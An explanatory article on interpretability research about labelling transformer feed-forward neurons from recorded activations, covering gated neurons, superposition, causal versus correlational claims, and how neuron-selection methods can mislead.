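# Labelling Transformer Neurons by Their Activations, and What the Labels Show About Mechanism

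## What a neuron is and what it means to label one

Large language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are neural networks with a stack of layers that repeatedly update a list of numbers for each token. Every layer contains thousands of small computing units called neurons. A neuron outputs one number for each token, called its activation, and researchers can record these activations while the model reads. If a neuron is strongly active on French text and barely active on anything else, they may call it a French neuron. This practice, called observational identification, picks out and labels neurons using only recorded activations, without changing anything inside the model.

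A label like that can mean that the neuron's activity correlates with French, that the neuron helps the model write French, or that the model's French depends on this neuron more than on others. How well a recording supports any of these claims depends on where in the computation the value was recorded, so we first describe the arithmetic of a layer.

### Inside a feed-forward layer

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. Each layer then updates that vector twice. The first update, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both the sport and the animal, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The second update comes from the feed-forward layer, which most papers call the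 MLP. This layer works on each token's vector separately and contains the neurons.

Both updates are additions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the vector as a running sum:

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so all later layers can use what a neuron adds in layer 5.

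In a plain feed-forward layer, neuron $i$ has an incoming weight vector $w_{\text{in},i}$ and an outgoing vector $w_{\text{out},i}$, each as long as the stream itself. Call the stream at the layer's entrance $x$. The neuron first takes the dot product of $x$ with its incoming weights, which is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as those weights. A simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ then turns the result into the activation. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally the neuron multiplies its outgoing vector by the activation, and the layer adds up these products over all its neurons:

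$$a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out},i} + b_{\text{out}}$$

The model learns the $b$ terms and the outgoing vector during training, and both stay fixed afterwards. Only the multiplier $a_i$ changes from token to token.

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent open models use a gated layer instead, in which each neuron has two incoming vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation for the most common type, SwiGLU, as a product:

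$$a_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x), \qquad \text{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}$$

Swish passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes strongly negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the other is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its outgoing vector from the stream. If the gate's dot product is −3, the activation is close to zero whatever the sign of the other factor. A gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and a log that records only the activation's absolute value, or only whether the gate was open, doesn't separate these two cases.

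Results also depend on which number a study records. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat the individual neuron as a unit. No such function acts separately on each coordinate of the layer's summed output, though some studies call those coordinates neurons too. Arora and colleagues compared the two on a subject-verb agreement test in Llama-3.1-8B, looking for the smallest set of units that could account for the model's choice of verb. The sets of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates.

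### What makes a neuron active, and what it does then

The formulas split a neuron into an input side and an output side. The incoming weights determine when the neuron is active, and the outgoing vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. The effect on the text also depends on which later neurons, attention heads and output weights respond to that addition. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) follows earlier work in calling the incoming weights "readers" and the outgoing vector a "writer".

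An activation record covers only a neuron's input side. Suppose a neuron is active on French text and pushes the model towards French words. Reversing the sign of its outgoing vector would make it push the model away from those words, and setting the vector to zero would leave it with no effect. Neither change would alter the neuron's recorded activations on a fixed text, or the label based on them, because those activations depend on the stream coming into the layer, and the neuron's output joins the stream only afterwards.

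Gerstner and Schütze found something close to this in 12 language models when they compared neurons' incoming and outgoing vectors. *Enrichment* neurons respond to a direction in the stream and add more of it, while *depletion* neurons respond to a direction and remove it. If the stream represents the guess that the next word is "review", both kinds of neuron for that direction activate, but the enrichment neuron strengthens the guess and the depletion neuron weakens it. Enrichment was more common than depletion in the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while later layers tended more towards depletion. So an early neuron and a late neuron with matching activation records could easily have opposite effects.

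A neuron's outputs can also show what its uses have in common when its inputs seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings: a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to be about computer security and the Bible, but it promotes "John" in both cases. An existing machine-written description, based on when the neuron is active, does not mention John. The sign of the activation matters here too, since the neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, by subtracting its outgoing vector.

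Part of a neuron's effect on the output can be read from the weights. Multiplying the neuron's outgoing vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives a list of the tokens it most strongly promotes and suppresses, as Avrahamy and colleagues explain. The list covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effects through later layers. Relying on inputs alone also makes a label depend on the dataset. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) points out that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit, and that a unit can look dead if nothing in the dataset activates it.

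### One neuron, several meanings

Labelling is harder still because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known case from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 is a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who searched for Korean-specific neurons using a collection of Korean and English news articles would probably mistake this neuron for one, because the articles would contain few citations, little dialogue and no HTTP requests.

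The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. As a toy example, suppose a layer has four neurons and the model needs to track six features: French, Python code, legal language, sarcasm, dates and recipes. Four neurons form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair, with both neurons going from 0 to 1 when the feature is present. A later unit can detect French by adding the activations of the French pair and responding only when the total is above 1.5. French gives a total of 2, and any other single feature gives at most 1.

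The scheme becomes ambiguous when several features occur together. If French activates neurons 1 and 2 and recipes activate 3 and 4, a French recipe activates all four. So would two other features together, if one activates 1 and 3 and the other activates 2 and 4. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent most of the time.

Neuron 1 belongs to three pairs, say those for French, Python and legal language. If we recorded it only on French and English prose, it would appear perfectly selective for French. Switching it off would stop the later unit from responding to French, but it would also stop that unit from responding to Python and legal language.

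Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show that superposition is the cause, and that polysemanticity can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. One of the three ways this can happen, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, is that features have separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. If French raises the activations of two neurons, and Python raises the first and lowers the second, both neurons respond to both features even though two neurons are enough for two features. Barez and colleagues also define "polysemantic" more strictly than most papers do. They require that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behaviour for both concepts, so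 recording activations alone cannot establish even polysemanticity.

The prevalence of this problem came into dispute in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic evidence for superposition was a misreading. The argument carries some weight because Cammarata helped to find the image-network circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in that network reads the combination. Cammarata also estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata calls the figure rough, and it depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. Because it counts poles, a neuron could have two clean poles and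 still mean two different things.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with a more systematic study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the rest in its effects, and that some are genuinely polysemantic. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the model they tested, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with a similar test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. These results are compatible with single neurons having tidy roles, but so many neurons are at work on any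 one token that it is hard to attribute a behaviour to a handful of them.

Shone and Dunlap's view is closer to Cammarata's. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But their test concerns what a neuron adds on a given occasion, while labels made from activations depend on what activates the neuron, and the texts that activate the "John" neuron still look like a jumble. "One neuron, one concept" may well hold for many neurons in current models, but for any particular neuron it remains a hypothesis, and comparing the neuron's activations on two kinds of text is a weak test of it.

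### Where the labels came from

Naming a cell after what excites it began in neuroscience. Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found some that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. Many other cells respond to several unrelated features, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses the same term for units in artificial networks.

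Researchers working on image networks adopted the method and much of the vocabulary. By 2014 they had found units for edges in early layers and for more complex patterns deeper in, and by 2017 they were matching units to labelled objects in photographs. According to the history in Barez and colleagues, people who inspected recurrent networks (the predecessors of transformers) trained on text by hand in 2015 and 2016 found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2019 Dalvi and colleagues automated the search by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, and using its weights to identify the relevant neurons.

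Research on transformers introduced many more labels. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) lists earlier work on task-specific, culture-specific, syntactic and language-specific neurons, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) adds skill, safety and knowledge neurons. In the past year, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reported emotion neurons in models that process speech, and *H-Neurons* (2025) reported hallucination-associated neurons.

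These labels are based on different kinds of recordings. The emotion study counts how often a neuron's gate activation is above zero, using only clips whose emotion the model recognised correctly. This count can miss neurons whose activations go negative for a category. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports such neurons for English. Both the negative and positive kinds are "English neurons" by their activations, but interventions showed that the negative ones helped switch the model out of English, whereas the positive ones helped produce it. *Safety Kernel* (2026) is more careful than most about applying labels. It calls neurons that differ in activation between safe and unsafe prompts only "candidates" until suppressing them has changed the model's behaviour.

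## Deciding which claim the labels are to support

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is strongly active just before a chat model refuses a request, and calls it a refusal neuron. At its weakest, this label could mean that the neuron's activity predicts refusal, so that someone who sees the activation can guess better than chance whether the model will refuse. A stronger claim is that changing the neuron changes the behaviour, for example that switching it off makes the model refuse less often. An even stronger claim is that the neuron performs a specific step in producing the refusal. It might, for instance, combine a sign of harmful content with a sign that the user wants instructions, and pass the result to later neurons that start the apology.

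It is best to choose among these claims before recording anything, because they need different experiments. Recordings are enough to show that the neuron's activations predict refusal. Showing that the neuron affects refusal requires an intervention, and showing that it performs a particular step requires interventions at several places and an account of how those places connect.

### The causal ladder

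The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on the insides of language models, with refusal as its main example.

The lowest level of claim is association. To test for it, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether a layer's activations help predict the refusals. If they do, an outside classifier can decode refusal from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal.

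At the next level, intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with chosen values, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares refusal rates with and without the change. If the rates differ, this change affects refusal on the tested prompts. The model may still have other refusal mechanisms, and the result may not carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

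The top level, counterfactuals, concerns a single run. For example, if a jailbreak got a harmful answer out of the model, one might claim that the model would have refused had certain activations been different. Even if that is true of this run, it may not be true of others.

The claim about prediction belongs to the lowest level of the ladder, and the claim that changing the neuron changes refusal belongs to the next. The claim about a stated step is harder to place. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a counterfactual answer would not establish a claim such as "layer 5 encodes location". Establishing it requires a structural model, which is an explicit account of the variables and how each depends on the others. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view, adopting the definition of a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to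 an effect. To show that the refusal neuron combines two signals, a researcher would have to change each signal and see the neuron respond as predicted, then change the neuron and see the later neurons respond as predicted.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify in practice. This seems too pessimistic for claims about single neurons. A transformer gives the same output when the weights, prompt and random choices are the same, so rerunning a prompt with one neuron switched off shows what the output would have been without that neuron. It is harder to test what would have happened if the model had taken the request to be harmless, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

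### Three neurons with the same record

A toy network shows why recordings don't get us past the lowest level. It has three neurons, A, B and C. Each outputs 1 when some concept is present in the text and 0 when it is absent, and the network's output is a score:

$$\text{score} = 3A + 0B - 1C$$

The three neurons are perfectly correlated with each other. Each also has an AUROC of 1.0, where AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher activation than a random text without it. When the concept is present, the score is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. The neurons differ only when we switch them off one at a time:

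| Neuron | AUROC | Normal score | Score with the neuron at zero | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | −1 | driver |
| B | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | bystander |
| C | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | brake |

Someone who had only the activations could call any of these "the neuron for the concept". Recording the score as well wouldn't help. Every text gives one of two results: all three neurons at 0 with a score of 0, or all three at 1 with a score of 2. If the unknown weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the data require only that

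$$a + b + c = 2$$

The true weights (3, 0, −1) satisfy this, but so do (0, 2, 0), which would make B the only neuron with any effect, and (−10, 5, 7), which would make A strongly inhibitory. A million more texts would give the same two results and rule out none of these possibilities.

Joshi and colleagues borrow three terms from statistics. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the effect of switching off A. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well, which here means all the weights that add up to 2. An estimand is *identifiable* if every explanation in that set gives it the same value. The sum of the weights is identifiable from the recordings because it is always 2, but the effect of A alone is not, because it could be any number.

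Interventions quickly narrow the set of possible weights. Setting A to zero lowers the score from 2 to −1, so $a$ must be 3 and $b + c$ must be −1. Setting B to zero changes nothing, so $b$ is 0 and $c$ is −1. Mueller and colleagues describe the standard measure for such tests, the indirect effect. It is the result of a normal run minus the result with the neuron set to some other value. In the toy network, the indirect effects equal the weights: 3, 0 and −1. In a real transformer, they are harder to interpret, partly because other neurons can make up for the missing one.

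Real neurons are rarely correlated this perfectly. If some texts activated A but not C, a statistician could try to estimate their separate effects on the score from recordings. The estimate would be right only if nothing else that affects the score varied with A and C, and a language model has many other neurons that might. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer that accurately predicts refusal because earlier layers represent another concept that affects both that layer and the refusal.

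According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. Additional assumptions can sometimes determine them, and so can experiments. Anyone with a transformer's weights can run these experiments, but Joshi and colleagues note that testing many neurons and judging the outputs takes a lot of resources. This helps explain the appeal of methods that need only recorded activations.

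### Encoded information and used information

Neuron B encodes the concept perfectly, but the network doesn't use it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguished what neurons in real models encode from what the models use. They mostly studied M-BERT, a multilingual transformer, and used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not a hidden unit in the feed-forward layer.

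They ranked these neurons by how informative they were about grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. Two of their three ranking methods use a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the attribute. One of these, GAUSSIAN, models each neuron's values as a bell curve and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves its predictions. PROBELESS uses no probe and compares a neuron's average values on, for example, past-tense and present-tense words.

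Antverg and Belinkov then ran two tests on the top-ranked neurons. In the first, they measured how accurately a probe could predict the attribute from them. In the second, they shifted the neurons towards their average for a different value of the attribute and counted how often the model produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". The GAUSSIAN method generally gave the most accurate predictions, but changing its neurons usually had the least effect. For Spanish number in layer 12, shifting 80 PROBELESS neurons produced the right word in the wrong form 40% of the time, while shifting 140 GAUSSIAN neurons did so only 16% of the time. The mismatch arises partly because the GAUSSIAN probe tended to memorise which words have which labels, which raises its accuracy without finding better neurons.

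A simple comparison of activations can still be a good way to find neurons worth testing. PROBELESS, which only compares recorded averages, did best at finding neurons that M-BERT uses, and in a second model, XLM-R, it shared the lead with the other probe-based method. However, it took interventions to show how well it did, and the neurons it found also tended to affect more than the attribute in question.

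The type of intervention also mattered. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top 50 PROBELESS neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37% of the model's predictions became the right word with the wrong gender, compared with none when they set the same neurons to zero. The estimand "changing these neurons changes the behaviour" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the neurons are changed.

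The gap between encoded and used information also appears in studies of whole patterns of activity. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. In the vectors of one such model, Coconut, earlier researchers had seen signs of a breadth-first search, in which the model considers several paths through a graph at once and gradually settles on the right one. The loop that feeds each vector back into the model was supposed to carry out this search, but Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that had the same training schedule and no such loop.

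They also removed the vectors, and Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph problems. So the vectors hardly mattered on the task where the search pattern had appeared.

### Labelling the parts of a microprocessor

When nobody knows the right answers, it's hard to say how often labels mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

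One of their analyses closely resembles neuron labelling. They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, and found that a few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five examples they presented were not directly related to the pixel's brightness, though a neuroscientist might have called them brightness transistors. They suspected that the tuning reflected differences between stages of the game.

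They also tried to infer cause and effect from the recordings using Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one part of a system helps to predict later activity in another. Some of the connections it found were real, such as the influence of the chip's registers (small memory slots) on its accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They could tell the true findings from the false ones only because they had the chip's design to check against.

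Jonas and Kording then jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while it stopped all three games for 1,560, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. An intervention on its own can therefore show that a game depends on a transistor without settling the claim about a stated step.

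The experiment was somewhat crude, because starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their interventions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Language model researchers can get closer to this with pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains, and similar caution applies to transformers, whose neurons were shaped by training rather than designed by engineers. Neurons might be more specialised than transistors, so we can't use the chip to estimate what share of neuron labels are wrong.

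### Features of the activations and features of the model

The brightness transistors illustrate a broader problem. Activations depend on the input, so they can reflect patterns in the input that the model never uses. Suppose legal documents have longer sentences than other texts in a dataset. A neuron that tracks sentence length would then look like a legal-language neuron, even if the model never uses the connection between sentence length and legal language.

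Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* generalizes this worry. It distinguishes *features of the activations*, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's activity, from *features of the model*, which are the variables that the model's own computations depend on. It argues that studying one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, because the activations don't contain the information about what later layers do with them. The post is mostly about methods that decompose activations into new sets of features, but it explicitly includes looking at individual neurons.

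One of its examples is a layer of ten neurons that takes in a number $x$ and approximates $x^2$ with a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. One neuron might be active only when $x$ is above 3, so the label "$x$ is above 3" would accurately describe the inputs that activate it. But everything after this layer receives only $x^2$, which is the same for 4 and −4. The label therefore describes information that is present in the activations but unavailable to the rest of the model.

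Models that haven't learned anything provide some evidence for the worry. A common way to score a description of a feature is to check how well it predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores don't separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. In a random transformer, a good score must come from the text or the architecture, since there was no training. The paper studied features found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of rarely active features, so its results don't show whether the same is true of individual neurons.

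Readers of the Apollo Research post replied that researchers can check which type of feature they have found by intervening on it and seeing whether the output changes as expected, or by repeating the analysis with shuffled labels or random weights. One author agreed that the argument is not conclusive. The argument is also weaker for feed-forward neurons, which are real units of the model's computation, than for features that researchers construct afterwards. For a neuron, the doubt is whether the label describes what the neuron contributes.

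### When prediction is enough

Sometimes a neuron's causal role doesn't matter much. If a company wants a warning when its chatbot is about to make something up, it needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour and comes early enough to act on, but the signal doesn't have to cause anything. In the toy network, driver A, bystander B and brake C would make equally good alarms because all three are active on exactly the same texts.

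Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues. In this version, researchers should choose practical test tasks relevant to their ultimate goal and measure progress by results on those tasks instead of by properties of the model's internals. Joshi and colleagues reply that we can infer little about other situations from success on a test task unless the evidence also rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. They give the example of probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed when the type of data changed.

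Suppose, for example, that a "hallucination neuron" actually responds to obscure names. If the model gets most questions about obscure people wrong in the test set, the neuron will predict its errors well. A hospital then deploys the model with access to patient records, and the model answers questions about obscure people correctly because it can look them up. The neuron still responds to their names, so an alarm based on it will flag these correct answers as errors.

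Knowing that a neuron causes the behaviour would not fully solve this. A model might have several ways of producing a false answer, and a monitor based on a neuron involved in one of them would miss the others. The most relevant test of a monitor is still whether it predicts the behaviour on topics, languages and situations that played no part in choosing the neuron. Apollo Research warns that features chosen from activations alone could mislead even a monitor, because they may have no clean causal relationship to the model's structure. This is a good reason to test a monitor widely and keep testing it after deployment, but a monitor that passes such tests is useful even if nobody can explain why it works.

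Prediction is not enough when someone wants to change the model. In the toy network, suppressing B to lower the score would have no effect, and suppressing C would raise it from 2 to 3. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that requirements depend on the task. A yes-or-no classifier only needs the two classes to stay separable. Steering a model towards a concept requires finding the right group of directions in its activations, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements.

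The wording of a claim can show which purpose it serves. "This neuron's activation on the last token of the prompt separates refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of 0.9" is a claim about prediction, and recordings can fully support it. "Setting this neuron to zero lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 20 percentage points" needs an intervention to support it. "This neuron controls refusal" can easily be read as either claim, or as something stronger. In a pilot audit of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported.

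## Selecting neurons from recorded activations

LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons (Tang, Luo and colleagues, *Language-Specific Neurons*, 2024), so even researchers who plan to intervene on neurons usually start by using recorded activations to narrow the list.

To select neurons by their activations, a researcher chooses two or more sets of inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as French and English texts, and records every neuron's activation on every token. The researcher then reduces each neuron's activations on a text to one number, scores how much that number differs between the sets, and keeps the neurons whose score passes a cutoff. The choices made at each step can change which neurons are kept.

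### Choosing the inputs

A score reflects any difference between the sets, whatever its cause. If the French texts are recipes and the English texts are court rulings, a neuron that responds to food will look like a French neuron. If the French texts are also longer, a neuron that tracks position in the text will look like one too.

The remedy is to use negative examples that share everything with the positive ones except the property, but such examples are hard to choose. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and of other people, a neuron that responds to all political content will pass. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will pass, because few random tokens are names. To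 rule out both, the negatives must include other people's names and political text that names no politician.

Random negatives can also hide rare cases. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to pick out the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Suppose a million tokens of text include 1,000 from paper titles and 1,500 from section headings, and the neuron is active on exactly these. A test set of the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others will contain only one or two heading tokens. The neuron will look nearly flawless, although 60% of its activations in the full text are on section headings.

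To find language-specific neurons, Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Wikipedia's articles cover different subjects in different languages, so comparing languages this way also compares subject matter. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues applied the same method to sentences translated into all 18 of their languages. This keeps the topics the same, but with only 30,000 words per language, the estimates for rarely active neurons are less certain. The same sentence may also take many more tokens in one language than in another.

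A text collection labelled as one language may also contain others. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) removed sentences in which more than 5% of the tokens came from outside the main language before training bilingual models on web text. For Indonesian, they filtered out about 48 million mixed sentences while collecting 64 million clean ones. Such mixing distorts measurements of how often a neuron is active in each language. If a tenth of the tokens in an "Indonesian" collection are English, a neuron that is active on 60% of English tokens and no Indonesian ones will appear to be active on 6% of Indonesian tokens.

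The most tightly controlled contrasts use pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Its units are coordinates of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons, but the design would work for either.

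Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether their units for agreement (as between a subject and its verb) simply respond to changed words. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, keeping the grammar intact, and selected units that responded to the swap. About 13% of these units were also agreement units. Different types of agreement shared 15–23% of their units with each other and 6–8% with other grammatical phenomena. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. That may be right, but some of the units may respond to word changes in general, since they overlapped more with the word-swap units than with those for other kinds of grammar.

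Some properties cannot be isolated by matching examples. *H-Neurons* contrasts 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts with 1,000 that it answered wrongly in all ten. Requiring ten out of ten removes lucky guesses, but it also means that the two sets contain different questions, and the ones the model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure topics. A classifier trained on these sets also predicted errors on biomedical questions, with an accuracy of 66–76% across six models. This suggests that the classifier isn't just detecting a quirk of trivia questions, but it may still be detecting obscurity, because biomedical questions can be obscure too. Comparing right and wrong answers to the *same* question would hold obscurity fixed, but it would restrict the study to questions the model answers inconsistently, where the differences may come from random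 sampling.

### Reducing the recordings to one number

Researchers don't all record the same value. Tang and colleagues record the gate's value after its nonlinear function. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) search for neurons that respond to toxic language, and record the value before the nonlinear function. They also count every output of the linear layers outside attention as a neuron, not only the hidden units of the feed-forward layer.

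*H-Neurons* instead measures how much a neuron adds to its layer's output, because a highly active neuron with a short outgoing vector adds little:

$$\text{contribution}_i = \frac{\lVert a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}\rVert}{\lVert \sum_j a_j\, w_{\text{out},j}\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. A neuron with an activation of 1 and an outgoing vector of length 4 scores higher than one with an activation of 3 and a vector of length 1. The paper calls this score a measure of "causal efficacy", which is too strong because a neuron can add a long vector that no later component responds to. Lengths also have no sign, so adding a vector and subtracting it give the same score.

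The next choice is how to combine a neuron's activations across tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a one-token insult in a 20-token comment and 0 on the other 19 tokens. Its maximum is 6 and its mean is 0.3. Another neuron with an activation of 0.3 on all 20 tokens has the same mean but a maximum of only 0.3.

Suau and colleagues use each neuron's maximum activation over a text, which suits toxicity because one word can make a whole comment toxic. But a longer text gives a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so if the toxic comments were longer than the others, many irrelevant neurons would have higher maxima on the toxic ones. The maximum also misses a neuron that responds to insults with strongly negative activations.

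The mean works better for properties of a whole text, such as its language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) averages activations over each prompt, as do Gurnee and colleagues when they look for language neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that a mean can't distinguish a neuron that is active throughout French text from one that is active only on French nouns, so they also checked activations on individual tokens.

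Kryvosheieva and colleagues use only the activations at the last token of each sentence. The model has processed the whole sentence by then, so the two sentences in a pair are easy to compare. However, this method misses units that respond at the ungrammatical word but are no longer active by the end of the sentence.

With a chatbot, the researcher must also choose between using activations on the prompt tokens and on the answer tokens. *H-Neurons* uses only the answer tokens that state the fact, because it argues that filler such as "The answer is" would dilute the signal. It uses the remaining tokens as extra negative examples so that the classifier doesn't select neurons that are always active. But a neuron's activation on answer tokens depends partly on the words themselves. If wrong answers were more often dates, neurons that respond to dates could be mistaken for hallucination neurons.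 Prompt tokens avoid this problem and come early enough to allow a warning before the model answers. They may also be where the model recalls the fact, since Gurnee and colleagues cite evidence that feed-forward neurons matter most for recall on the last token of the subject's name, which is usually in the question.

### Scoring two sets of inputs

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean on one set, $m_1$, and its mean on the other, $m_2$. This favours neurons whose activations are large and variable in general. Welch's t-statistic, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues use, corrects for that by dividing by the uncertainty in the difference:

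$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations in the two sets, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of texts. Because of the $n$ terms, $t$ keeps growing as the researcher adds texts, even if the neuron separates the sets poorly. AUROC doesn't have this problem. If $z^+$ is the neuron's value on a random positive text and $z^-$ its value on a random negative one, then

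$$\text{AUROC} = P(z^+ > z^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(z^+ = z^-)$$

Two invented neurons show how much the choice matters. Neuron P has means of 5.0 and 4.0 in the two sets, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Neuron Q has means of 0.5 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The AUROC values assume normally distributed activations.

| Neuron | Difference in means | t, 500 texts per set | t, 50,000 texts per set | AUROC |
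|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 0.53 |
| Q | 0.3 | 15.8 | 158 | 0.76 |

Ranking neurons by difference in means puts P first, though P barely does better than guessing. With enough texts, P's t-statistic would also look impressive on its own.

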